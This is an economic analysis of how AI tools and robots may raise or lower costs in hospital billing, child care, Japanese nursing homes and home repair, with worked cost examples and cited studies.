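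The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes how researchers started with hospitals whose use of AI was public, then found others nationwide with similar billing patterns. It suggests that AI coding may account for $663 million of inpatient spending, and more aggressive coding for at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. If these totals include hospitals identified by their billing, the reasoning is partly circular, because it treats a steep rise in coding as both evidence of AI use and an effect of it.

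One comparison avoids this problem. After a hospital announced it was switching to AI, its measure of patient complexity rose by 6.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the same state. But this is only one hospital, which the association chose as an example.

The $942 million is better read as an upper limit on the cost of AI coding in these admissions than as an estimate of it, because it is the apparent cost of the whole increase in patients recorded as complex, whatever caused it. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association as saying that this increase "appears to have added" that sum. Luke Chalker, an executive at the association, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI was playing a role.

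### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals say their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes rising complexity to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are.

That figure is inconclusive, because hospitals' own diagnosis codes determine the index. If hospitals record more complications, the index rises even when patients are no sicker. Ageing is also gradual and affects nearly every hospital, so it doesn't explain why coding jumped at a few of them, or why anaemia diagnoses in one maternity service rose eightfold in two years.

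The hospitals' better argument is that their records used to be incomplete. In *Payer study* (2026), published by HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, Shawn Stack points out that doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with iron or just monitor it. Ericson adds that under official coding rules, extra monitoring is a valid reason to record a diagnosis, though she concedes that some hospitals probably record this one too often. HFMA also describes a study by the consultancy Trilliant Health of six health systems that had announced the use of scribes. All six shifted towards higher-paid office visits. According to the study, fraud is an unlikely explanation, partly because doctors may have billed too little before.

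Hospitals also question the insurers' motives. Insurers save money when they reject a hospital's diagnosis, but they have defended additional diagnoses when these raised their own payments. Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members, and a federal advisory commission reported in 2025 that inflated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them. The insurers' interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, though hospitals have an equally strong interest in defending the codes.

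The dispute over accuracy matters less to patients than to the two industries. If the mother in the example really was anaemic, the $18,000 bill is correct under the rules, but she still pays $600 more for the same iron tablets. Drawing on a workshop of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and officials, PHTI concluded in its report that even accurate coding of this kind would push up costs. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told STAT that all sides privately agreed that scribes were raising coding intensity (Trang (2026)). Hospitals gain nothing by admitting this, so their agreement is persuasive evidence that scribes have this effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

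A University of Minnesota study due for completion in December 2026 could provide one. The researchers will use Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes (McDill 2026, *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*). They plan to separate spending due to more visits from spending due to more intensive coding. This would extend the UCSF comparison to the whole country, but claims alone can't show whether a costlier visit involved more care. Independent reviewers would have to read the notes to determine that, ideally without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

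### Claims software against denial software

Insurers have responded with AI of their own. Some use it to review claims, and some use automated rules to pay for a cheaper category of visit than the doctor billed, a practice called downcoding. Hospitals then use AI to write appeals. Suppose coding software costs a hospital $10 million a year and brings in an extra $50 million from one insurer. If the insurer's software also costs $10 million and cuts its payments to the hospital by $50 million, payments return to their original level, but the two together spend $20 million a year on software.

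| Gain or loss, $ million a year | Insurer doesn't use AI | Insurer uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doesn't use AI | No change | Hospital −50, insurer +40 |
| Hospital uses AI | Hospital +40, insurer −50 | Hospital −10, insurer −10 |

Each side is $40 million better off with the software than without it, whatever the other side does. So both buy it, the payments cancel out, and together they spend $20 million that patients will eventually cover. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that such spending could become an "administrative arms race".

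Something similar can happen with prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. PHTI cites estimates that each request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If AI halves these costs but the two sides exchange twice as many messages, they save nothing and must still pay for the software. Workshop participants described "bot wars" of this kind. PHTI found that AI may lower costs for individual organisations but had not lowered them for the whole system.

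The effects on patients don't fully cancel out. In Medicare Advantage, the private insurers' version of Medicare, patients or doctors appeal only 12 percent of refusals, but 82 percent of those appeals succeed. If insurers' software refuses more requests, many people could lose care they were entitled to, though software that makes appeals easy to write could help more of them get it. Downcoding can also hurt small and rural providers, which are less likely to have AI coding tools but may face the same cuts as hospitals that do.

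Not all of this checking is wasteful. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorisation reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. AI could make it cheaper by settling requests during the visit. A doctor might learn at once that the insurer will approve 12 sessions of physiotherapy but needs more evidence for 18. The company Optum Rx reported 88 percent fewer appeals in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, but that is the company's own result, and PHTI considers such systems far from ready for general use. Still, administrative complexity wastes an estimated $266 billion a year in the US, so removing a tenth of that waste would save about $27 billion.

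### Payment rules that would return savings to patients

The most direct remedy is to lower the payment for a category as easier cases move into it. Suppose an insurer pays $18,000 for each of the 40 births in every 100 that have a complication, and $15,000 for each of the other 60. If software then moves 15 of the cheaper births into the higher-paid category, the insurer's total bill rises by $45,000. Lowering the $18,000 payment to about $17,180 would keep the total the same, and nobody would have to decide which diagnoses were justified. But a hospital whose coding hasn't changed would then lose money on its genuinely complicated births.

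PHTI suggests a more targeted version, in which insurers cut the price of high-level visits only for practices whose coding suddenly rises. Later, payers could also revise fees to reflect the work that AI has taken over. If a visit's paperwork became free, Medicare could lower its fee by up to $30 and pass the saving on to patients and taxpayers. Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency that runs Medicare, expects AI to raise costs at first and lower them later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Whether the later savings reach patients will depend partly on how quickly the agency revises its fees.

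The Blue Cross insurers want payment to depend more on clinical indicators and on the treatment a patient receives. This would stop a hospital from charging more for a diagnosis that didn't affect the patient's care. But if a hospital had to give a transfusion to get the higher payment, it would have a reason to give transfusions that patients didn't need.

None of these rules would reward a clinic for avoiding an unnecessary visit. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that payment per service discourages clinics from buying tools that reduce visits. A clinic that replaces a $200 visit with a $20 message loses $180 in revenue. If the insurer instead paid a fixed annual sum per patient, the clinic would keep the $180, and the insurer could recover part of it when it next set the sum.

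A fixed annual sum gives the clinic a reason to provide too little care, so the insurer has to check patients' health and waiting times. If the sum is the same for every patient, clinics will also avoid the sickest ones. If it rises with recorded illness, clinics gain from recording more diagnoses, as the private Medicare insurers did. An insurer can limit this by fixing its total payments and using diagnoses only to divide the money between clinics. A clinic that recorded more diagnoses would then get a larger share at the others' expense, but patients would not pay more overall.

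## Child care and elder care

Most of a nursery's spending goes to the staff who look after children, so AI can't lower its fees much by taking over the office work. AI also can't raise those fees through diagnosis coding, as it may raise hospital bills, because nurseries charge by the hour or day.

### What an hour of nursery care costs

Suppose a carer costs a nursery $20 an hour and looks after four infants. That comes to $5 an hour per child. Rent, food, office work and other costs add $3, of which $0.80 is paperwork.

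| Cost per child-hour | Carer | Paperwork | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5.00 | $0.80 | $2.20 | $8.00 |
| Paperwork becomes free | $5.00 | $0 | $2.20 | $7.20 |
| Free paperwork, and carers' pay rises 20% | $6.00 | $0 | $2.20 | $8.20 |
| Five infants per carer, paperwork as before | $4.00 | $0.80 | $2.20 | $7.00 |

If paperwork cost nothing, care would cost 10 percent less. A 16 percent rise in carers' pay would be enough to cancel that saving, and a 20 percent rise would more than cancel it. If carers' pay grows 2 percent a year faster than general prices, the saving will be gone in about seven and a half years.

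The carer's share in this example, 62.5 percent, is close to real figures. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Economics of Child Care Supply in the United States* (2021) puts wages at 50 to 60 percent of a centre's costs at minimum, and higher for infants because they need more adults per child. The Department for Education's *Breakdown of total provider costs* gives a fuller breakdown for England in 2025.

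| Share of costs, England | Private nurseries | Voluntary nurseries and playgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 74% | 82% |
| Rent or mortgage | 9% | 6% |
| Food | 4% | 2% |
| Books, toys and equipment | 3% | 2% |
| Energy and business rates | 4% | 1% |
| Training and recruitment | 2% | 1% |
| Other | 5% | 5% |

Paperwork is not listed as a separate cost, and much of it is presumably staff time. The $0.80 in the example is probably too high. At that rate, a nursery with 50 children who each attend 45 hours a week would spend about $94,000 a year on paperwork, enough for nearly two full-time office workers at $25 an hour. English nurseries and playgroups average 51 registered places and 12 childcare staff, and few of that size would need two office workers. Even if software did all the paperwork, the saving seems more likely to be about 5 percent.

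### Prices, pay and turnover

The average US price of child care was $13,184 a year in 2025, according to Child Care Aware of America's *Child Care in America*. That is 10 percent of the median income of a two-parent household and 33 percent of a single parent's, according to the organisation's *Child Care Prices Rival Major Household Expenses* (2026). Between 2021 and 2025 the price rose 23 percent, slightly less than the 24 percent rise in prices generally. That period included a burst of general inflation, so it is weak evidence of the long-run trend. In England, the price of a part-time nursery place for a child under two nearly tripled between 2001 and 2024, according to Coram Family and Childcare's *Childcare Survey 2026*. Public funding has since cut the bill for eligible working parents.

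Infant care in a US centre costs about $15,600 a year, 25 percent more than care for a four-year-old. The difference in staffing costs is probably larger. If one carer can look after ten four-year-olds, the costs in the example come to $5 per child-hour, while the infant figure is $8, or 60 percent more. Centres therefore seem to keep infant fees down by charging more for older children, which would give them little reason to open more infant rooms.

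US child care workers earn low pay, with a median of $16.82 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, up from $15.41 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Childcare Workers*. This 9 percent rise should have increased a nursery's costs by about 5 percent, but the average price rose by less than half a percent that year. The two wage figures come from different samples, so part of the gap between costs and prices may not be real. Nurseries can't have absorbed the difference for long, because most for-profit centres have margins below 1 percent, according to the Treasury report.

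Parents' earnings help limit what nurseries can charge, and therefore what they can pay staff. A parent who takes home $18 an hour and pays $8 an hour for each of two infants keeps $2 for each hour worked. If the hourly fee rises by $1 per child, that parent has nothing left after paying for care and may withdraw both children.

Low pay also drives staff away. Treasury cites estimates that 26 to 40 percent of US child care workers leave their jobs each year. *Who Leaves?* (2026), which followed 14,373 teachers at publicly funded centres in Virginia, found that 38 percent had left their site within a year. Turnover in England is lower, at 14 percent in nurseries and playgroups and 7 percent in school-based settings, according to the Department for Education's *Childcare and early years provider survey* (2025). The school-based settings also pay more than the nurseries and playgroups.

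A randomised trial gives better evidence that money would help keep staff. Researchers at the University of Virginia offered teachers at some sites $1,500 if they stayed in their jobs for eight months. The Treasury reports that nearly a quarter of the teachers without the offer left in that time, compared with 13 percent of those with it. For a full-time carer with four infants, the bonus is about 27 cents per child-hour, a third of what would be saved in the example if paperwork cost nothing. A nursery that spent the saving on this bonus would charge parents almost as much as before, but fewer infants would lose a carer they knew.

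### What AI can do for a nursery

Nursery software can use AI to draft a child's daily report, write to parents and propose a staff rota. The nursery saves money if this reduces an office manager's paid hours, but not if it frees up time for a carer who has to be in the room anyway.

Many home-based child carers have no office manager. In a survey of 785 of them, NAFCC (2026), the US association for family child care, found that long hours and administrative demands were a growing constraint on their work. Software that wrote their records would mostly benefit the carers, by freeing up their evenings. It could also help families if it kept carers in business. The number of childminders in England fell by 39 percent between 2018 and 2025, though paperwork is only one possible reason.

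Filling empty places may save more than cutting paperwork. A room with nine infants needs three carers if each can look after at most four, so the carers cost $6.67 per child-hour. With twelve infants, they cost $5. The $1.67 difference is twice the total cost of paperwork. The Department for Education found that 16 percent of full-day places in English nurseries and playgroups were spare in 2025, with the most on Fridays. Software could match families who want two or three days a week to the gaps, but it can't increase demand for Fridays. Each infant would also get less attention, since each carer would have four infants instead of three.

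Cameras and breathing sensors can make a nursery safer, but the law still requires the same number of adults. Time saved on forms or on watching the children is therefore weak evidence that care has become cheaper. A useful study of nursery software would measure paid hours, children per adult, staff departures and fees.

In the US, a real saving would probably reach parents or staff, because margins are thin and owners could keep little of it once their competitors had the same software. In England, by contrast, London Economics' *2025 Childcare Provider's Finance Report* (2026) found that 43 percent of private nurseries took in more than £1.20 for every £1 of costs, while some other providers were making heavy losses. On average, 63 percent of a provider's income came from government-funded hours. As with Medicare's fees, a provider keeps any saving on those hours until the government changes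 the rate. The cost of an hour of care rose by 8 percent in 2025, so there was no overall saving to share.

### How many children one adult may look after

Relaxing the limit on infants per carer would cut costs more than perfect office software would. In the example, raising the limit from four to five would lower the cost of an hour of care by 12.5 percent, to $7. A limit of three would raise the cost to $9.67.

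The best-known evidence on such rules comes from two versions of a study of US child care centres. In *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry, Exit*, Hotz and Xiao (2006) combined census data on centres with state regulations and accreditation records, and found that stricter ratio rules discouraged new centres from opening and reduced the number in operation. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) looked at child care regulations more broadly and found that they cut the number of centres mainly in poorer areas and raised quality mainly in richer ones.

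Both versions account for lasting differences between states, so the result doesn't simply reflect strict states having fewer nurseries to begin with. States may still have changed their rules when the market was changing for other reasons. The number of centres is also an imperfect measure of supply, because the remaining centres may grow. But the pattern makes sense, because a richer family can pay the higher price and gets better care for it, while a poorer family may lose its nearest nursery.

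The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, cites an estimate that requiring lead teachers to have a high school diploma raised child care prices by 25 to 46 percent. The rule did not change ratios, so the estimate does not show how they affect prices. It also looks too high. In the $8 example, carers' pay would have to rise by 40 percent to raise prices by 25 percent, and the rule covered only lead teachers. Fewer nurseries and higher mark-ups could explain some of the remaining increase, but probably not all of it.

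Supporters of looser ratios argue that strict rules can harm the children they are meant to protect. Families who can't afford a nursery may turn to informal care that nobody inspects. According to another Cato Institute article, strict ratios may also hold down pay, because they limit how much revenue each carer brings in. In the example, a carer with four infants brings in $20 an hour after other costs. With a fifth infant at the same fee, the carer would bring in $25, and the nursery could raise pay by a quarter. If that kept experienced carers in their jobs, the children might be better off even in a larger group.

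The nursery would not have to spend the money on pay, however, and looking after five infants is harder, so some carers might leave sooner. Parents also can't easily see how staff treat their children during the day. Makridis (2021), in *Minimum Quality Regulations and the Demand for Child Care Labor*, notes that this lack of information is a common justification for quality rules. A nursery that cut staff could charge less and look the same to parents at drop-off, so more careful nurseries would lose customers to it.

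The deeper objection is that parents are paying for attention. A carer who divides an hour equally among four infants gives each 15 minutes, but with five infants each gets only 12. The price falls by 12.5 percent but the attention falls by 20 percent, so the price of a minute of attention rises from about 53 to 58 cents. Labour productivity would rise by 25 percent if measured in child-hours, but not at all if measured in minutes of attention.

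An adult can share some kinds of care among several children, but not others. One adult can read to five children at once, and sleeping infants need little except someone nearby, but changing a nappy or comforting a crying baby takes an adult's full attention. Looser staffing rules would therefore do less harm for older children, or during naps, than for infants who are awake. For infants, I would treat a cut in staff hours as a worse service until a study of the children themselves shows otherwise.

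### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

There is more evidence on machines in elder care, because Japan has subsidised robots in nursing homes since 2015. The country had a severe shortage of care workers, whose average pay in 2017 was only 7 percent above the average minimum wage. Most of the robots are far simpler than the humanoids described earlier. Many are sensors that warn staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Others help a worker lift someone from a bed into a wheelchair.

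*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, of which 26 percent had at least one robot. Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because the adopters were larger and perhaps better managed, so the study uses differences in subsidies between prefectures. Homes were more likely to have robots where the prefecture planned to subsidise more robots. If those plans affected staffing only through robots, researchers can use the extra adoption they caused to estimate how robots affect staffing.

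| Difference in homes with robots | Simple comparison | Using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% (could be chance) | +28% |
| All nurses | +7% | +39% |
| Regular care workers | +3% (could be chance) | −8% (could be chance) |
| Part-time and temporary care workers | +8% (could be chance) | roughly doubled |

Robots did not lead these homes to employ fewer people. The homes seem to have hired more part-time and temporary workers, and they were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. But the survey did not record workers' hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have added staff even though its total hours of care were unchanged. Eggleston and colleagues say full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed.

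The figures in the right-hand column are hard to take at face value. They come from a model in logarithms, and the paper reports the model's estimates directly as percentages, which understates large effects. An exact conversion implies that the number of part-time and temporary care workers nearly triples, from an average of about 12. That would mean that a subsidy of at most about $1,000 per robot led a home to hire more than 20 such workers, with no detectable rise in revenue to pay them. Some of these workers may have replaced regular staff, or prefectures with generous robot subsidies may have differed in other ways that raised staffing.

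The findings also seem to have changed over time. A summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, apparently based on an earlier version of the research, reports little effect on overall staffing and more departures among regular care workers. The safest conclusion is that early robots did not reduce the number of jobs, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

### Bed sores, falls and staff time

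*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) uses later surveys of Japanese homes, from 2020 and 2022, to examine the quality of care. As homes adopted robots, they used restraints less and had fewer bed sores, and staff moved towards tasks that depend on human touch. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a commentary from the US technology think tank ITIF, reports that productivity and revenue rose by 2 percent.

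The increase in staff was much smaller than in the 2017 study. The researchers' summary for the Cato Institute reports that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 3 percent more caregivers, or 1.2 people. However, homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls. These are all associations, and a home that was improving for other reasons might also have bought robots. Fewer bed sores are still a plausible result of better monitoring, because staff can prevent many of them by turning a resident in time.

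Workers are less enthusiastic about monitoring robots than managers are. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, 72 percent said the robots relieved staff of mental stress. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, only 42 percent of workers who had used the robots said the machines reduced the psychological burden, and 32 percent said they reduced visits to residents' rooms. Robots also create work, since someone has to fix them and help residents use them.

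A sensor saves labour most clearly by making visits unnecessary. If a night worker checks 20 residents every two hours and each check takes three minutes, the checks fill half the shift. A sensor that made half of them unnecessary would free 30 minutes in every two hours. A small home with one night worker would still need that worker, so the gain would be faster responses and better sleep for residents. A larger home might manage with three night workers instead of four, if three could still respond to two emergencies at once.

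Lifting aids can save labour by letting one worker do a job that used to take two. A five-minute lift by two workers takes ten minutes of staff time, so a device that lets one worker do it in seven minutes saves three. A device that takes one worker eleven minutes adds a minute of staff time, but it may still be worth having because it can prevent back injuries. In one Japanese government survey, 14 percent of people who had quit care work named back pain as a reason.

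Japanese law leaves homes some room to cut staff. It requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, and the long-stay homes in the 2017 study had one for every 1.2. Even at that ratio, there would be about five residents for each worker on duty if everyone worked 40 hours a week, because a home is open for 168.

Cutting staff would not directly lower what residents pay, because the Japanese government sets the fees and homes can't charge less to attract residents. About 97 percent of places in long-stay homes are already taken, so families are more likely to benefit through better care, or through beds that stay in use because the home can still find staff.

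## Home repair and building

AI that saves a technician's time could make repairs cheaper without making them worse. A customer with a broken air conditioner only wants it to work again, and loses nothing if the repair takes half as long. Child care is different because a nursery charges for an adult's time with the children.

### The bill for a failed air conditioner

Air conditioners often stop because a capacitor, a small part that helps start the motor, has failed. Replacing one costs $150 to $400, including labour, according to the home improvement site This Old House. *What it actually costs to run your HVACR business*, a guide from the US contractors' association ACCA, puts the cost of a technician and van at $84.40 an hour and overhead at another $40 to $50. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HVAC Contractor Business Model* (2014) gives 12 percent of revenue as a typical profit target.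 The table uses these figures to break down the bill roughly, assuming half an hour each for travel, diagnosis and repair, and $20 for the part. Its last two columns are rough estimates of what AI could save.

| Part of the bill | Cost | Cautious AI saving | High AI saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | $42 | $4 | $8 |
| Diagnosis | $42 | $11 | $21 |
| Hands-on repair | $42 | $0 | $0 |
| Overhead | $68 | $14 | $34 |
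| Capacitor | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Profit | $29 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $243 | $29 | $63 |

The breakdown may slightly double-count driving and insurance, because ACCA's hourly cost already includes some of both. Even so, hands-on work is only about a sixth of the bill, and overhead is the largest item. MCAA (2016), an association of mechanical contractors, explains that service technicians need a lot of office support to take calls, send out vans, bill customers and deal with repairs that went wrong.

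The high estimate assumes that software halves overhead, better routing cuts driving by a fifth, and customer photos and a guided checklist halve diagnosis time. The bill then falls by 26 percent if the firm's profit stays the same in dollars and the software is free. The cautious estimate assumes cuts of 20 percent in overhead, 10 percent in driving and 25 percent in diagnosis time, which lower the bill by 12 percent.

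The high estimate would be hard to reach. ACHR News, a trade publication, gives typical accounts for a medium-sized firm. Wages not counted in the cost of sales are 7.35 percent of revenue in those accounts. If those wages pay the office staff, cutting all office jobs would save about $18 on this bill instead of $34, and the total saving would be 19 percent. Owners also answer phones and write quotes, so the most that could be saved may be somewhat higher.

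Time saved on driving or diagnosis lowers costs only if the firm uses it to book another job. Saving 21 minutes on each 90-minute call would let a technician complete six calls in a 7.5-hour day instead of five.

Knowing the fault in advance could save much more on jobs where the technician would otherwise have to fetch a part from a supplier. That trip takes about an hour and costs $84, more than everything in the high estimate. ACCA puts the loss from five such trips a month at nearly $22,000 a year per van, which is probably more than twice the true loss. It works out at more than $360 an hour, whereas contractors typically charge $75 to $150 an hour for labour, according to Housecall Pro, which sells software to them.

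The same dollar saving is a smaller share of the bill on bigger jobs. A new compressor costs $1,000 to $3,000, and according to the manufacturer Trane, much of that pays for labour, such as safely recovering the refrigerant. Saving $63 on a $2,000 bill cuts it by about 3 percent.

Profit is the least certain item. ACCA gives the national average for residential service as about $75 an hour, which could make the profit on this call as much as $112 instead of $29. In the ACHR News accounts, profit is 3.4 percent of revenue. If ACCA's figure is more accurate, stronger competition could cut the bill more than AI could.

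### How much tradespeople use AI

So far, AI has saved tradespeople much less time than even the cautious estimate assumes. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates from a nationally representative US survey that generative AI saved 1.5 percent of working hours in installation, maintenance and repair jobs in the second quarter of 2026. That is less than a minute and a half of a 90-minute call. The figure was 2.0 percent in late 2024, so the saving does not seem to be growing, though both figures rely on workers' own rough estimates. Anthropic's research on where people use AI also found almost no measurable use in these jobs, according to Collision Repair Mag's *AI Exposure*.

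*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that 34 percent of workers in construction and extraction occupations use AI in some way. Bick and colleagues put the figure for the whole construction industry at 44 percent. The industry figure is probably higher because it includes office staff, though both figures change by several percentage points from one quarter to the next.

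Builders mostly use AI for office work. NAHB's *Builders' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of US home builders, found that 20 percent used it for advertising and 11 percent for analysing markets or planning projects. Fewer than 5 percent used it for any of ten other functions, including running automated equipment. Across all industries, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that production, distribution and purchasing are among the functions where firms are least likely to use AI. The US Census Bureau found no significant growth in AI use between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and most repair firms are probably that small.

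Software companies report bigger gains. In a survey by ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, 38 percent of firms reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent a year earlier, according to Contracting Business' *ServiceTitan Report Finds AI Adoption Doubles Among Commercial HVAC Contractors*. The survey covered commercial contractors, who benefited mainly in estimating costs and managing bids. Those tasks matter less for a household repair.

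The trade magazine Builder reports a survey by the home design platform Houzz in which construction firms using AI said they saved 4.7 hours a week, which Houzz valued at $244,000 a year. Houzz calculated that value from the hours saved, a 40-hour week and average annual revenue, according to KBB's *Houzz Survey Finds AI Adoption Soars Among Construction and Design Pros*. It seems to have assumed that saving 4.7 hours of a 40-hour week, or about 12 percent, is worth 12 percent of a firm's revenue. That makes sense only if everyone in the firm saved that much time and the firm sold all of it.

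### Licences and less experienced workers

AI might save more by helping less experienced workers handle a job alone. If an apprentice and van cost $50 an hour instead of $84, the firm saves about $52 on a 90-minute call, nearly as much as in the high estimate. If an experienced technician has to redo one job in ten, that costs about $13 per call, leaving a saving of $39, or 16 percent of the bill. AI guidance would save the most if it kept these repeat jobs rare.

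Licensing rules often prevent firms from saving money by using AI to help unlicensed workers do repairs. Many US states let only licensed plumbers and electricians work unsupervised, and qualifying usually takes an apprenticeship of four or five years. If a licensed worker must also be in the house, the firm saves nothing because it has to pay both workers.

Some rules apply to materials as well as workers. A commenter on *Air Conditioner Repair*, a blog post by thezvi, recalls that refilling a home unit used to take about $200 of tools and refrigerant, but that buying the refrigerant now requires a professional licence. The commenter calls this overregulation, but the rule exists because common refrigerants are powerful greenhouse gases if they leak.

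Licensed workers also have an interest in keeping the work to themselves. Potter (2025) points out in *Labor Productivity in Construction* that plumbers' unions have lobbied against codes that allow plastic pipe instead of copper, because plastic is easier for non-plumbers to install. The unions would have the same reason to oppose letting apprentices work alone with AI guidance.

Licensing is most justified where bad work can hurt people who didn't choose the contractor. A badly fitted gas pipe can injure the neighbours, while the wrong capacitor in an air conditioner usually just leaves the customer without cooling. States could relax the rules for low-risk repairs first, or let a licensed worker check photos of the finished job. A ten-minute check would cost about $14, so the firm would keep most of the saving.

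### Who keeps a saving on repairs

Home repair is far less concentrated than hospital care. The 2007 economic census counted 92,572 plumbing, heating and cooling businesses with about 11 employees each (Olsztynski, 2011, *How Many PHC Contractors Are There?*). The Department of Energy puts the cost of starting a heating and cooling firm at up to $100,000, or much less for an owner who leases trucks and buys used tools. In the textbook model used earlier for clinics, ten similar firms competing in one town would pass on to customers about 91 percent of a saving they all made.

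In that model, customers compare prices. But someone whose air conditioner fails in a heatwave may hire the first firm that answers the phone, and few customers can judge a diagnosis. In thezvi's case, one firm declared two air conditioners beyond repair and quoted $28,000 for new ones, but a technician from another firm had both working in two hours.

This is only one story, but contractors do have an incentive to replace equipment instead of repairing it. The Department of Energy reports that contractors earn a gross margin of about 45 percent on equipment and much less on labour, and that they generally avoid jobs that take many hours. Software that helps technicians sell new units could therefore lead households to spend more, much as medical coding software can raise hospital bills.

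Marketing presents a similar problem. The Department of Energy puts the cost of winning a customer at $200 to $300, many times the $29 profit on the example repair. AI could make advertising cheaper, but if every firm in town advertises more, the firms mostly win customers from one another and have little saving to pass on.

Whether customers benefit also depends on whose time AI saves. Where technicians are fully booked, cheaper office work doesn't produce more repairs, so firms have little reason to cut prices. ACCA advises contractors to raise their target profit when business is booming. Faster diagnosis, by contrast, lets technicians do more repairs, and firms may have to charge less to fill the extra slots.

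### Data centres and the pay of electricians

Data centres compete with households for workers, as in Danco's air-conditioner essay. The Texas Tribune reports that a data centre near Abilene, Texas, offers electricians twice what a homebuilder's subcontractors can pay. Some Abilene electricians have left for sites that pay at least triple, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), which cites CNBC. ITIF (2026) reports a smaller gap nationally, with data centre jobs paying up to 30 percent more than typical construction jobs.

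Suppose $60 of the technician's hourly cost in the repair example is pay and benefits. If a repair firm has to raise pay by 30 percent to keep its staff, the bill goes up by $27, or 11 percent, which nearly cancels the cautious estimate of the saving from AI. If the firm has to double pay, the bill goes up by $90.

Firms can't replace skilled tradespeople quickly, because new ones need years of training. Suppose data centres hire a tenth of a town's electricians, and customers buy about 5 percent less electrical work when its price rises by 10 percent. The price would then have to rise by about 23 percent to reduce demand to what the remaining electricians could do.

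Payscale concludes in *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* that data centres are not dramatically raising construction wages across the country. It reports that base pay rose over 12 months by 3.6 percent for one grade of heating and cooling mechanic and by 5.6 percent for one grade of plumber. A 3.6 percent rise adds about $3 to the example bill.

This is partly because data centres are still a small share of construction. Builders were spending $59.3 billion a year on them in May 2026, up 23 percent from a year earlier but only 8 percent of private nonresidential construction, according to AGC, a contractors' association. Data centres make up a larger share of electricians' work, because electrical subcontractors receive an estimated 45 to 70 percent of a data centre's construction budget, according to the electricians' union.

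Evidence of an effect is more plentiful near the data centre sites. The consultancy Oxford Economics found that building costs rose by more than 7 percent in a year in markets such as Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9 percent nationally. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* that pay for skilled tradespeople is rising faster than pay in homebuilding in states with many data centre projects. Builders there will find it harder to keep their electricians. Hansen (2026), in *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*, describes a Georgia survey that found the competition for workers was affecting other projects.

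Brookings, a think tank, found no effect of data centres on local wages, although home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. A family near a new data centre could therefore face a more expensive house without earning more. Electricians' pay could still have risen without changing the wage result, because they are a small part of any local workforce.

Estimates of worker shortages don't settle the matter. ITIF cites a shortage of about 439,000 construction workers in November 2025, and Voltgrid News reports a contractors' association estimate that the industry needed to hire 349,000 workers in 2026. Both figures cover all construction, so most of the missing workers could be needed outside home repair and building. Contractors also benefit from publicity about shortages if it brings them more trainees.

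Data centres have therefore probably raised building costs in a few regions, and may have raised repair bills there too. A large national effect on repair prices looks unlikely so far. Oxford Economics reports that apprenticeships, agreements between states to recognise each other's licences, and a weaker housing market have given some relief. The boom may help households later. ITIF reports that the new jobs have encouraged more people to train for skilled trades, and if construction slows just as they qualify, repairs could become cheaper than they would have been without the boom.

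### Why factory-built housing has not cut costs much

Making houses in factories could reduce the labour needed, but even eliminating labour costs would lower the price of a new single-family home in the US by only about 30 percent. Construction accounts for about 60 percent of the price, and labour for about half of that, according to Potter.

Factories also add costs. Workers must divide the house into pieces small enough for a truck, strengthen them for the journey and join them on site. Suppose a factory uses 30 percent less labour, which cuts construction costs by 15 percent, but transport, stronger pieces and extra connections add 10 percent to those costs. The net saving is 5 percent of construction costs, or 3 percent of the price of the house.

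A small market makes it hard to earn back the cost of a factory. US builders complete about a million single-family homes a year, while Americans buy about 15 million cars. Because houses are bulky, a factory can usually serve only places within about a day's drive. Within that area, sites differ in slope, soil and climate, and the country has around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions with their own requirements. Potter finds little evidence for the claim that buyers who want unique homes are to blame.

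Cheaper materials would help little, because factories already make timber, concrete and plasterboard in huge volumes at very low cost. Many builders would like to replace plasterboard because it takes a long time to install, but every alternative so far has cost substantially more.

New methods are also risky for builders. Many subcontractors rely on shared habits to fill in the many details their drawings leave out. An unfamiliar method requires more design work and training, and one misunderstanding can delay everyone else. Building codes often specify how to build instead of how the building must perform, and new provisions can take years to approve. Provisions for tall wooden buildings took more than a decade to get into the US model code.

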